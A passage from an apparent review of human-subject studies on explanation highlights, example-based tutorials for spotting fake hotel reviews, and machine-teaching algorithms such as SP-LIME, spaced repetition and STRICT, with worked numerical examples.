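The models also received attribution scores as numbers in text, so even a model that ranks explanations as people do cannot test how people read coloured highlights. People might judge a long word more important because it has more red in it, or take a pale shade for no colour at all. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such models to narrow down a list of methods before a user study, not to replace the study.

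### When highlights helped

The best evidence on when heatmaps help comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), in which online participants learned to predict image classifiers on three different tasks, with and without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, and with one that sorted leaves into groups that untrained people could not tell apart. They did not help people predict a classifier's mistakes on everyday photographs from ImageNet.

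Explanations seem to help people predict a model when they can apply what they saw to a new case. A heatmap that marks the snow behind an animal shows almost the whole rule, and people can look for snow in the next photograph. When a classifier confuses two similar objects, however, the heatmap may mark the same object whichever label the classifier chose. LIME helped with census records, which always have the same columns, and the word lists for BERT applied to every review. People could rarely apply the coloured words of a single text to a new one.

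Highlights also helped when people could see them and the task was to act on them, either by editing the marked words or by following a classifier that was better at the task than they were. When people follow a better classifier, the classifier's label alone provides most of the benefit.

Predicting a model better does not by itself lead to better decisions. In Hase and Bansal's study, attribution scores improved people's predictions of a model's output on census records. Chen, Liao and colleagues also used census records, but attribution scores did not improve people's judgements of income. The studies differ in many ways, but their results do not necessarily conflict, because a person who is shown the model's answer doesn't need to predict it and can improve on it only by recognising when it is wrong.

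## Tutorials built from examples with highlights

People who see highlights only while deciding a case cannot learn beforehand what the colours mean or how useful they are. Lai and colleagues suspected this was one reason highlights had helped so little, so in 2020 they put a tutorial before the task. They hoped people would learn the classifier's patterns in the tutorial and then apply them to new reviews, ideally with no further help.

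The linear classifier was trained on 1,280 of the 1,600 hotel reviews, and the other 320 were used to test both models and people. BERT labelled 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, and the linear classifier 86.3%.

### Ten reviews or six rules

One kind of tutorial consisted of ten reviews from the training set. For each review, the person went through the same steps:

1. Read the review without colours and choose "genuine" or "deceptive".
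2. See the true label, the classifier's label and the ten words with the largest weights in red or green, with a sentence that lists the words of each colour.
3. Wait at least ten seconds before going on.

The classifier correctly labelled as deceptive a review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" The red words were "ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will", and the green ones were "on", "that" and "very". Nothing on the screen explained why people inventing a hotel stay would write "back" or "will".

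The other kind of tutorial was a list of six written rules, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Lai and colleagues paraphrased them from earlier papers on deceptive reviews:

- Fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation.
- They are more emotional, whether they praise or complain.
- Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space ("small", "bathroom").
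- Fake reviews contain more verbs.
- They contain more superlatives.
- They contain more phrases of the type "what a lovely day".

None of the rules mentions "Chicago", although the one about concrete detail nearly explains it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reused the list almost unchanged in a study of debugging as a form of training. Lai and colleagues also tested showing participants the rules for 15 seconds, then ten examples, then the rules again for 15 seconds.

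### How software can choose the ten reviews

Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reviews. The simplest was to draw ten at random. Another was SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues had designed to give people a general picture of a model from a few explained cases. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the weight that word $j$ has in review $i$, or zero if the word has no highlight there. The importance of a word over all $n$ reviews is

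$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

and SP-LIME looks for the set $S$ of at most $B$ reviews whose highlighted words have the greatest total importance:

$$\arg\max_{S,\,|S|\le B}\; \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\big(\exists\, i \in S : W_{ij} > 0\big)\, I_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of words, and $B$ was 10. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if at least one chosen review highlights word $j$ and 0 otherwise, so highlighting the same word in a second review adds nothing.

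The table applies this to four invented reviews, using the miniature classifier's weights. The last column shows the sum of the importance of each review's words.

| Review | Chicago | on | my | very | Total importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| D | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |

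With more than a thousand reviews, comparing every possible set of ten would take too long, so SP-LIME builds the set greedily, one review at a time. Suppose there is room for two. Review A comes first because its total is highest. With "Chicago" and "on" covered, B would add 0.7 for "my", C would add 0.6 for "very", and D would add nothing, although D's total is higher than C's. The method picks B and ends with a score of 3.7, but B and C together would have covered all four words and scored 4.3. Greedy selection can therefore miss the best set, but for this kind of objective it always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

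The formula also ignores the signs of the weights, which is a bigger problem for teaching. With the signs included, reviews A and B have sums of +0.6 and +1.7, so the classifier labels both deceptive, and a person who studied them would never see a genuine review. Ten reviews from a real dataset are unlikely to be that one-sided, but SP-LIME does not balance the labels.

The third method, spaced repetition, was new. Education research has found that people remember material better if they meet it again after a gap. Lai and colleagues therefore counted a word only if it came back later in the tutorial:

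$$\arg\max_{S,\,|S|\le B}\; \sum_{j=1}^{d} U_j\, I_j, \qquad U_j = \mathbb{1}\big(\max\{k : W_{kj}>0\} - \min\{k : W_{kj}>0\} \ge 3\big)$$

where $k$ is a review's place in the tutorial. "Chicago" counts if it has a highlight in the first and fourth reviews, but not if it has one only in the first and third. The 63% guarantee does not carry over to this objective. It requires that a review never adds more when it comes later, whereas here a word's first appearance adds nothing and a later one adds everything.

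A tutorial made of randomly chosen reviews would also repeat common words. If software highlights a word in 40% of all reviews, ten random reviews satisfy the spacing condition for that word about 89% of the time. For a word highlighted in 20% of reviews, the figure is about 50%. Careful selection can therefore make little difference for the most common words and matters mainly for rarer ones, which are less useful on the next review.

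### Sixteen students think aloud

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while they took a tutorial and judged 20 reviews. Four students got the rules, four got examples chosen by SP-LIME, four got examples chosen by spaced repetition, and four got both the rules and spaced-repetition examples.

All eight students who had seen the rules remembered and used a couple of them. They mainly complained that there were too many to memorise, and they wanted to look at the list during the task.

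Seven of the 12 students who had studied examples memorised words. One of them recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A few worked out something more general. One student noticed that a review offered nothing specific and called it deceptive, which is close to one of the written rules.

But all 12, including the four who had also read the rules, were confused about why the highlighted words counted as deceptive or genuine, and felt they would have learnt better with a reason for each word. General rules apparently did not answer questions about particular words.

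In response to the interviews, Lai and colleagues made people guess before they saw the colours. They also added questions to check that people understood the task, because some students had thought that an AI wrote the fake reviews.

### Tutorials without help during the task

For the first experiment, Lai and colleagues recruited 480 American workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 80 to each of six groups. Five groups each took a different tutorial based on the linear classifier: the rules, random examples, SP-LIME examples, spaced-repetition examples, or the rules with spaced-repetition examples. The sixth group was a control and had no tutorial. Everyone then judged 20 test reviews without colours or predictions. They were paid $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer.

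Every tutorial group was more accurate than the control group, but accuracy reached only about 60%. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the groups given random examples (p = .007) or rules (p = .018) did significantly better than the control group. The group given rules with examples came close (p = .10). Differences between the six groups accounted for just 3.3% of the variation in people's scores.

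Lai and colleagues preregistered their predictions that examples would beat rules, selected examples would beat random ones, spaced repetition would beat SP-LIME, and the combination would do best, but the data supported none of them.

They concluded that all the tutorials were similarly effective, but the experiment can't establish that. With 20 answers per person and 80 people per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points from chance alone. With six groups to compare, a difference has to be about five points to be significant. Selected examples could have been two or three points better or worse than random ones, and the experiment would probably have missed it. The results do make it unlikely that either selection method has a large advantage.

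People's opinions of the tutorials did not match the accuracy results. Of the 400 people who took a tutorial, 73.8% found it helpful, and the share was as high as 90% for rules with examples. Random examples had the strongest evidence of raising accuracy, but people were significantly less likely to call them helpful than the rules or the combination. This may be because a list of rules feels more like a lesson than ten reviews with words highlighted in red and green.

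### Highlights after a tutorial

Lai and colleagues thought that people might have learnt more than they could recall, so the second experiment added real-time assistance. Another 480 workers all took the tutorial with rules and spaced-repetition examples. The researchers chose it because participants had liked it best, although its effect on accuracy had not been significant. Each group of 80 then judged 20 reviews with a different amount of help:

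| Help on each review | Compared with no help |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Unsigned highlights | no significant difference (p = .67) |
| Signed highlights | better (p < .001) |
| Signed highlights and the classifier's label | better (p < .001) |
| The same, with the rules on request | better (p < .001) |
| The same, with a statement that the classifier is about 86% accurate | better (p < .001) |

Signed highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the label, the rules and the accuracy statement did not significantly improve accuracy further. One would expect this if signed colours already reveal the classifier's answer.

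Unsigned highlights did not significantly help, and this result is more informative about the tutorial. These highlights marked the ten most important words in blue, and people had just seen ten reviews where red and green showed which label such words support. Anyone who remembered that "Chicago" goes with fake reviews and "bathroom" with genuine ones could have used the blue marks to find these words quickly. The lack of a significant benefit therefore suggests that few people remembered which label many of the words support.

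With signed highlights, 26 of 320 people (8.1%) did better than the classifier on the 20 reviews they were given, compared with 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues see this as a reason to hope that people and models together can outperform models alone. Some of the 26 must have been lucky, because with so few reviews, a person can beat the classifier by disagreeing with it once or twice and happening to be right.

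Everyone in the second experiment took the tutorial, so the experiment could not show whether the tutorial made the highlights more useful. An earlier study by Lai and Tan had found a similar improvement from real-time assistance with hardly any training. The third experiment tested the tutorial's effect with 480 new workers in six groups. They saw highlights from the linear classifier's weights, from LIME applied to BERT, or from BERT's attention weights. For each kind of highlight, one group first studied ten spaced-repetition examples and the other had no training. The software chose the examples separately for each method because each method identifies different words as important.

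Trained people were more accurate with all three kinds of highlight, and the overall effect of training was significant (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷). The kind of highlight mattered more, explaining 13% of the variation in scores compared with 4.9% for training. Accuracy was highest with the linear classifier's highlights, at about 70% after training, followed by LIME and then attention, and all of these differences were significant.

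BERT was the better classifier, but its highlights were less useful to people. Lai and colleagues attribute this to complexity, and more specific differences might also explain it. The linear classifier's weights are exact and the same in every review, while LIME's scores are approximations that can vary between reviews, and the attention highlights were unsigned. The experiment changed all of these at once, along with the teaching examples, so it does not show which difference mattered.

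### Which part of the tutorial did the teaching

In each step of an example tutorial, people practised judging a review, then saw its true label, the classifier's prediction and highlights on the words that counted. The control group had none of these. People who trained on random examples did better than the control group, but the improvement could have come entirely from ten rounds of practice with feedback rather than from the highlights. Testing this would require a group that studies the same ten reviews with their true labels but no highlights, and none of the three experiments included one.

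Highlights were not necessary for an improvement of this size. The group with written rules saw no examples or colours, yet it was one of the two groups that significantly beat the control group.

In the third experiment, people may also have learnt to follow the colours rather than to recognise fake reviews. The classifier happened to be right about all ten examples in every tutorial, and people were told so each time. Trusting the colours was then a simple and useful lesson for judging the next 20 reviews, which had signed highlights. This cannot explain the first experiment, where people had no colours to follow during the task. It also does not easily explain why training helped with BERT's attention weights, which do not show whether a word suggests that a review is fake or genuine.

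All three experiments measured task accuracy rather than forward simulation, so they do not show whether anyone understood the classifier. A person who is right about 60% of the reviews could agree with a classifier that is right about 86.3% of them on anywhere from 46% to 74% of the reviews. At 74%, the person has learnt a good deal about what the classifier does, while at 46% they have learnt something true about fake reviews that the classifier does not use.

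### The same people before and after a tutorial

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, repeated part of this work with a different design. They had 100 Mechanical Turk workers judge ten hotel reviews each. The workers then took a tutorial in which they studied ten other reviews, selected using SP-LIME's method, with true labels, predictions and explanations. Afterward, they judged the original ten again without help, and a third time with the explanations but not the predicted labels.

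Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation, with 25 workers per kind. One showed the familiar red and green words from a linear classifier. The other three came from a logistic regression model that looks for patterns instead of single words, for example "nothing" followed shortly by a positive word. One of these listed the ten strongest patterns. The other two used AXPLR, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's method, which first adjusts the scores for overlaps, so that "delicious" counts for less in "nothing delicious". The deep version of AXPLR also let people expand a pattern to see which others strengthened or weakened it.

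The scores are averages out of ten. The last column gives the model's own score on the same reviews.

| Explanation | Before tutorial | After tutorial | After tutorial, with explanations | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the linear classifier | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| List of patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, shallow | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, deep | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

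The tutorial alone had no significant effect. Across all 100 people, accuracy was 54.9% before it and 54.6% after it. Based on the spread of the scores, the margin of error is at most about four points either way, so it would be somewhat surprising if the tutorial's true effect were as large as the significant gains in Lai and colleagues' first experiment. With explanations on the screen, accuracy rose to 66.1%. The rise was significant for each of the four kinds of explanation, and the kinds did not differ significantly from each other.

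The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the later one's design may have hidden some learning. People judged the same ten reviews again with their earlier answers in view, and many may have kept those answers. But seeing earlier answers should also have discouraged changes in the final round, and people changed many answers there. The final round also gave them a third look at each review, so the explanations may not account for all of that increase.

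Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people how they had recognised fake reviews. One person who got eight out of ten with the linear classifier's colours answered, "If it has more red than green", which is the shortcut that signed highlights allow. Others had picked up real patterns, such as frequent use of the city's name or "my" close to "I". These answers come from the highest scorers, so they show what people can learn from such a tutorial, not what most people learned.

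One high scorer also thought that fake reviews repeat "Chicago" so that search engines will find them. This is almost certainly wrong for these reviews, since their writers were paid to imagine a stay for a research dataset. The theory did no harm because it leads to the same answers as the real reason. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that people do not need to know why a pattern works in this task as long as they can learn it and apply it. Lai and colleagues had instead concluded from their interviews that highlighting the important words is not enough, and that a tutorial also needs to explain why those words matter.

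### Explaining why a word counts

In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), Qu, Arguello and Wang tested ways to supply the missing reason. They trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon product reviews and looked for words that pushed predictions in an unexpected direction. For example, "fit" counts as negative in reviews of car parts, because buyers expect a part to fit and rarely mention it except to complain when it doesn't.

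In the main part of the study, 300 online participants each studied four such words and judged which sentiment the classifier associated with them. They worked in six groups of 50 with different combinations of three tools:

- a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contain the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contain it
- common phrases around the word, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for "minutes"

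People who had only the pie chart could correctly judge which way a word counted, but did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Examples and phrases helped people explain why the word counted, and the best results came from combining the chart with either one. A tutorial with ten highlighted reviews gives people little evidence of which way a word counts or why, because they may see that word only once or twice.

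However, the words around "Chicago" do not explain why people who write fake hotel reviews use it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, asked language models for reasons instead. They trained a classifier on the same 1,600 reviews and gave four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the 30 words that were consistently most predictive. The models proposed nine patterns, including that fake reviews favour generic terms and prominent place or brand names ("Chicago", "hotel", "millennium") and that genuine reviews mention concrete landmarks ("street", "river" and similar words).

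Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so Qu and colleagues tested whether the patterns held in the data. All four models labelled the reviews 2 to 4.5 percentage points more accurately when the prompt included the patterns. This supports the patterns as a group but doesn't show that any particular one holds.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also tried to find patterns without the list of words. Its accuracy at labelling the reviews depended on where the patterns in its prompt came from:

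| Source of the patterns | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No patterns | 66.9% |
| The model's general knowledge | 59.9% |
| 60 labelled reviews | 62.7% |
| The classifier's 30 words | 69.6% |

The language model did worse with patterns drawn from 60 labelled reviews than with no patterns. People are not language models, but the result suggests that reliable rules are hard to find in a handful of examples, and the tutorials offered only ten. The classifier's words helped because they summarize evidence from the whole collection.

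A reason can also help with reviews where the word itself does not. Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier that used single words was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for one that used only the nine patterns and 77.9% for one that used both. In those cities, too, the local city name was one of the strongest signs of a fake. Someone who has learnt that invented reviews tend to name the city can therefore use that in Houston, where memorising "Chicago is deceptive" would not help.

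Even so, the language models may not have found the right reason. Qu and colleagues think that fake reviews give the hotel's full name, including the city, to reinforce the brand. Lai and colleagues think that people who imagine a stay have no specific places to mention, so they name the city instead. Both theories predict that fake reviews will name the city, so tests of predictive accuracy cannot decide between them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests also don't establish that the patterns describe how the classifier works.

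Qu and colleagues summarise the best evidence that reasons help people, a crowd study with 220 participants. People who had seen the patterns were significantly better at detecting fake reviews on their own than people who had seen only the predictive words. The students' complaints in 2020 had shown the need for this comparison, and the result supports Lai and colleagues' view that people learn more from reasons than from marked words. It does not show whether a reason has to be correct to help or only has to sound right.

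Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who judged reviews using the classifier's label and highlights, with and without the patterns. All eight found the highlights alone confusing, as the 12 students had. With the patterns, they stopped guessing about single words and started comparing the classifier's reasoning with their own. Seven accepted some patterns and rejected others, mostly depending on whether they already believed them.

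## How machine teaching chooses examples for a learner

Lai and colleagues' methods for choosing reviews, which did no better than random selection, were based only on which words the reviews covered, not on what a person would conclude from them. Machine teaching chooses examples by predicting what the learner will conclude. The teacher, usually a computer program, already has the rule and a model of how the learner's beliefs change after each example. It uses this model to search for the examples that will lead the learner to the rule.

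### Learning in reverse

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns a model. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, describes the inverse problem: given the algorithm and the model it should return, find the best set of examples. In Zhu's general formulation, the teacher solves

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\; R_T(\hat\theta) + \lambda E_T(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D)$$

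where

- $D$ is the teaching set, the examples the learner will see
- $A$ is the learner model, which turns a set of examples into a belief
- $\hat\theta$ is the belief the learner ends up with
- $R_T$ is the teaching risk, which measures how far $\hat\theta$ is from the target $\theta^*$, for example as the squared distance $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$
- $E_T$ is the teaching effort, such as the number of examples, with a higher cost for examples that are harder to take in
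- $\lambda$ sets how much risk the teacher will accept to save effort.

If the learner must reach the target exactly and every example takes the same effort, the best set is the smallest one that works, and its size is called the teaching dimension. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so practical methods find a good set that may not be the best.

A teacher who knows a rule can't always teach it by stating it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rocks but can't transfer that ability directly to a student, and so picks out informative samples. Similarly, software can print every weight of a linear classifier, but nobody could memorise thousands of them.

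### Two examples that locate a boundary

Zhu and colleagues show how far a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. They use items spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Items at or above a boundary $\theta^*$ are positive, and the rest are negative. The learner is given this rule but not the value of $\theta^*$, which it must estimate to within 0.001.

| Who chooses the examples | Uncertainty after $n$ examples | Examples needed |
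|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draw) | about $1/n$ | about 1,000 |
| The learner | $1/2^n$ | about 10 |
| The teacher | as small as the teacher likes | 2 |

If a learner must find the boundary between negative and positive items on a scale from 0 to 1, $n$ random examples narrow it to a gap of about $1/n$, between the highest negative item and the lowest positive one. In active learning, the learner chooses which items to have labeled. Asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows that the boundary is at 0.3 can narrow the interval to 0.001 with two examples, a negative item at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005.

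This works for any learner who looks at the right feature and draws a boundary that fits both examples. Suppose the items are lines on a screen, and lines shorter than 0.5 belong to group X while longer ones belong to group Y. The teacher shows a line of length 0.4995 from group X and one of 0.5005 from group Y. The first is pale, with a darkness of 0.2, and the second is dark, at 0.8. A learner who attends to darkness will decide that dark lines belong to group Y and put the boundary somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, which fits both examples. But if darkness is unrelated to length in new lines, and half of them are longer than 0.5, the learner will classify only half of them correctly, wherever they put the boundary.

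The teacher can prevent this by making both lines equally dark, so that darkness cannot explain why their labels differ. But the teacher has to foresee and match every feature a person might notice, including thickness and position. This is rarely possible with text. Two hotel reviews that differ only in a street name would teach the difference between models A and B very efficiently, but real reviews differ in dozens of words. A teacher could write artificial examples, but Zhu and colleagues warn that these may look nonsensical to people. Teachers of people therefore usually choose from a pool of real cases.

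### STRICT: a learner who moves between rules

In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) modeled learners who may start with the wrong rule. In their model, the learner holds one rule, or hypothesis, at a time and keeps it as long as it gives the right answer. After a wrong answer, the learner randomly picks a rule from a fixed list, but is less likely to pick one that has conflicted with earlier examples. Their teaching method, STRICT, chooses examples from a pool whose correct labels the teacher knows.

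The teacher does not know which rule the learner holds, but can calculate the probability of each. Let $P_0(h)$ be the probability that the learner starts with rule $h$, and let $|h(x)|$ be the rule's confidence in its label for example $x$. After the examples in $D$, the probability is

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(h) \prod_{\substack{x \in D\\ h \text{ wrong on } x}} \frac{1}{1+\exp(\alpha\,|h(x)|)}$$

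Each contradiction lowers a rule's weight, and lowers it more if the rule's prediction was confident. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly learners react to contradictions, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In older models of teaching, a single contradiction eliminated a rule, which corresponds to an infinite $\alpha$.

The teacher would like to minimise the learner's expected error, but finding the smallest set that does so is NP-hard. STRICT therefore adds one example at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

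$$F(D) = \sum_h \big(P_0(h) - Q(h \mid D)\big)\,\text{err}(h)$$

where $Q$ is the weight of a rule before division by $Z$, and $\text{err}(h)$ is the share of the pool that the rule gets wrong. An example scores highly if it takes a lot of weight away from rules that make many mistakes.

Here is a round with invented numbers. The target is model B's rule, that a review is deceptive if it names the city but no street. The learner might instead believe that any review naming the city is deceptive (the city rule), or that any gushing review is (the gushing rule). Each of the three rules starts with a probability of 1/3, and $\alpha$ is 2. The pool has five reviews:

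| Review | True label | City rule | Gushing rule | Increase in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. City, no street, gushing | deceptive | right | right | 0 |
| 2. City, no street, plain | deceptive | right | wrong (confidence 0.5) | 0.097 |
| 3. No city, gushing | genuine | right | wrong (confidence 1) | 0.117 |
| 4. City and street, plain | genuine | wrong (confidence 1) | right | 0.059 |
| 5. No city, plain | genuine | right | right | 0 |

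The city rule is wrong on one review in five and the gushing rule on two in five, so the learner's expected error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3, or 20%. Showing review 3 would multiply the weight of the gushing rule by $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12, and increase $F$ by 1/3 × 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.117. This is the largest increase, so the teacher shows review 3 first. The weights are now 0.333 for the target, 0.333 for the city rule and 0.040 for the gushing rule. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%, and the expected error falls to 11.7%.

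A learner who holds the city rule gets review 3 right and so has no reason to change. In the next round, review 4 scores highest because it is the only one that contradicts the city rule. After the learner sees review 4, the target has a probability of 81%, and the expected error is 5.8%.

Singla and colleagues prove that STRICT brings the expected error down to $\varepsilon$ or less with at most

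$$\text{OPT}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon\right)\times\log\frac{1}{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}$$

examples. Here $h^*$ is the target rule, and $\text{OPT}(e)$ is the smallest number of examples with which any choice could reduce the error to $e$. If the target starts with a probability of 1/3 and the aim is 10% error, STRICT needs at most about 3.4 times as many examples as the best possible set would need to reach 1.7% error. So the guarantee compares STRICT with a perfect teacher who has a harder goal. It also applies only to learners who behave as the model describes.

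### STRICT with online workers

To use STRICT with real people, Singla and colleagues needed a list of rules that people might plausibly hold. They obtained it differently for each of three tasks, all with workers on Mechanical Turk:

- For two invented insect species, they drew the images themselves. The species differed in the size and colour of the head relative to the body, and the wrong rules ignored one of these features or used it the wrong way round.
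- For butterflies and moths, 60 workers first labelled 160 photographs. Software then worked out which images these workers treated as similar and what rule each worker seemed to follow, and the researchers put 15 of these rules on the list.
- For an endangered woodpecker, they used 13 features that other workers had marked in photographs, such as a red crown. The list had 339 rules, nearly all of which used at most two features.

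The insect task had 780 workers, the butterfly task 300 and the woodpecker task 520. Some workers had no teaching. The others classified teaching images and saw the right answer after each one. These images were chosen by STRICT, at random, or by an older method that treats a rule as eliminated once an example contradicts it. All workers then classified 10 or 16 new images without feedback.

STRICT significantly improved accuracy over no teaching in all three tasks (p < .001 for insects and woodpeckers, p = .01 for butterflies). This shows that practice with feedback helps, but not that careful selection does. STRICT's advantage over random images was borderline significant for insects (p = .05) and not significant for woodpeckers (p = .07). STRICT also did better than random images for butterflies, but the researchers report no p value for that comparison.

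The comparisons with random images are also less precise than the number of workers suggests. Singla and colleagues compared the average scores of groups that had seen equally many teaching images. The insect task had 13 groups of 60 workers, which would fit one untaught group and four lengths of teaching for each of the three methods. If so, the test used only four pairs of averages.

STRICT beat the older method more clearly on woodpeckers (p = .002). The older method is designed for a learner who drops a wrong rule after one contradiction, so it starts with difficult images. Once every wrong rule has been contradicted, such a learner would have understood, so the method picks the remaining images at random. STRICT starts with easy images and moves on to harder ones, although nobody programmed that order.

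### Updating the estimate after each answer

STRICT fixes its sequence in advance, so someone who has already understood review 3 still has to study it. Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, had software choose each image after seeing the student's answer to the last one. Each step of their teaching works like this:

1. The software shows an image without its label, and the student chooses a class.
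2. The software updates its estimate of how the student would classify every other image.
3. It reveals the right answer.
4. It selects the next image.

For step 2, the software assumes that students classify similar images alike. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is $w_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma\|x_i - x_j\|^2)$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are lists of features from a neural network and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two of the classes are the Chinese characters for "grass" and "stem". Suppose a student has called one image "grass" and another "stem". If a new image has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second, and no other image affects it, the software estimates a 75% chance that the student would call it "grass". With many images, the estimate for each unseen image also depends on the estimates for other unseen images.

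In step 4, the software calculates, for each candidate image, what its estimates would be if the student labelled that image correctly. It then picks the image that would leave the lowest expected error on all the images the student has not seen. Picking the image the student seems most likely to get wrong tends to select strange images instead, such as a barely legible character, which teach little about the others.

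Johns and colleagues tested five ways of choosing teaching images, using pictures of Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals and leaves. People saw three teaching images per class, 9 to 15 in total, and then took a test with ten images per class. Between 25 and 35 people completed each combination of method and subject.

| How the software chose the images | Average test score |
|---|---|
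| Adapting to the student's answers | 0.73 |
| At random | 0.67 |
| The image the student seems most likely to get wrong | 0.66 |
| Same rule as the adaptive method, but fixed in advance | 0.64 |
| The most typical image of each class | 0.58 |

The adaptive method was significantly better than random selection (p = .014) and each of the other methods. The comparison with the fixed sequence is the most informative because both use the same selection rule, but the fixed version assumes that the student answers every question correctly. Without the student's real answers, the rule did no better than random selection. However, everyone who studied a subject with the fixed version saw the same images, so its low score may be partly due to an unlucky set, whereas random selection averages over many sets.

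People who saw the most typical images did well during teaching because the same few images kept coming back, but they did badly on new ones. So good performance in a tutorial can be misleading.

For leaves, the adaptive method did no better than random selection. Each class was a genus containing several species that look different. People tended to assume that a class has one typical appearance, and focused on a single species. The software also never discards a student's earlier mistakes, so an image the student once mislabelled still distorts the estimates after the student has learnt better.

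### Examples for a learner with limited memory

In the threshold example, the best pair lies as close to the boundary as possible. But Patil, Zhu and colleagues found in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014) that such examples can be worse for people than random ones.

They used a psychological theory in which people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. For lines that are either "short" or "long", the probability of answering "long" for a line of length $x$ is

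$$p = \frac{(b+S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}}{(b+S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}+(b+S_{\text{short}})^{\gamma}}, \qquad S = \sum_i e^{-c\,|x-x_i|}$$

$S_{\text{long}}$ is the line's total similarity to all remembered long examples, and $S_{\text{short}}$ is its total similarity to the short ones. The constant $b$ stands for irrelevant memories, $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and $\gamma$ represents memory capacity. A person who can recall only a few examples when deciding has a low $\gamma$ and sometimes relies on the wrong ones. Fitting the formula to earlier data gave $b = 5.07$, $c = 2.96$ and $\gamma = 4.80$. To model unlimited memory, Patil and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 48.

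Suppose a learner has seen ten short lines of length 0.435 and ten long lines of length 0.565, and now sees a line of length 0.8, which is clearly long. If the learner has limited memory, the formula gives only a 70% chance of answering "long", because the line is almost as similar to the short examples as to the long ones. With unlimited memory, the chance is above 99.9%. If the example lengths had been 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the learner with limited memory would answer "long" 98% of the time.

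Patil and colleagues had software search for the best 20 examples for each kind of memory. For limited memory, it put the examples of each category in a clump far from the boundary. For unlimited memory, many sets were equally good, including clumps near the boundary and examples spread evenly outwards from it. These are the accuracies the formula predicts:

| Teaching set | Limited memory | Unlimited memory |
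|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Evenly spread | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 60.3% | 78.4% |
| Random | 66.8% | 73.8% |

Nobody could score above 78.4% on average, because the correct labels of the test lines were partly random.

The researchers then trained each of 600 online participants on one of the four sets and tested them on 60 lines. Compared with random examples, people did significantly better with far clumps or evenly spread examples and significantly worse with near clumps. The formula predicts this pattern for limited memory. When shown the two near-boundary lengths side by side, 97% of participants could tell them apart, so poor eyesight was not the cause.

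Zhu reports accuracies of 72.5% for the set designed for limited memory and 69.8% for random examples. The gain of 2.7 points is about a third of the distance from random examples to the best possible score. Some of this gain may come from the examples' labels rather than their positions. The random examples, like the test lines, had partly random labels, while each line in the designed sets was labeled according to the side it lay on. This difference does not affect the comparison between near and far clumps, because both had consistent labels.

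Psychologists call this kind of training set idealized because it leaves out ambiguous cases. It can teach people a rule well, but it doesn't show them how often the rule has exceptions.

Human teachers differ in where they start. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked people to teach a robot a boundary on a line and found three distinct strategies. One fitted the principle of starting with easy cases, which contradicts the advice to show the two cases closest to the boundary. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) studies how people choose examples of a category. Their choices best matched picking a set that together represents the whole category, rather than picking the most typical or most varied members.

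### When the learner model is wrong

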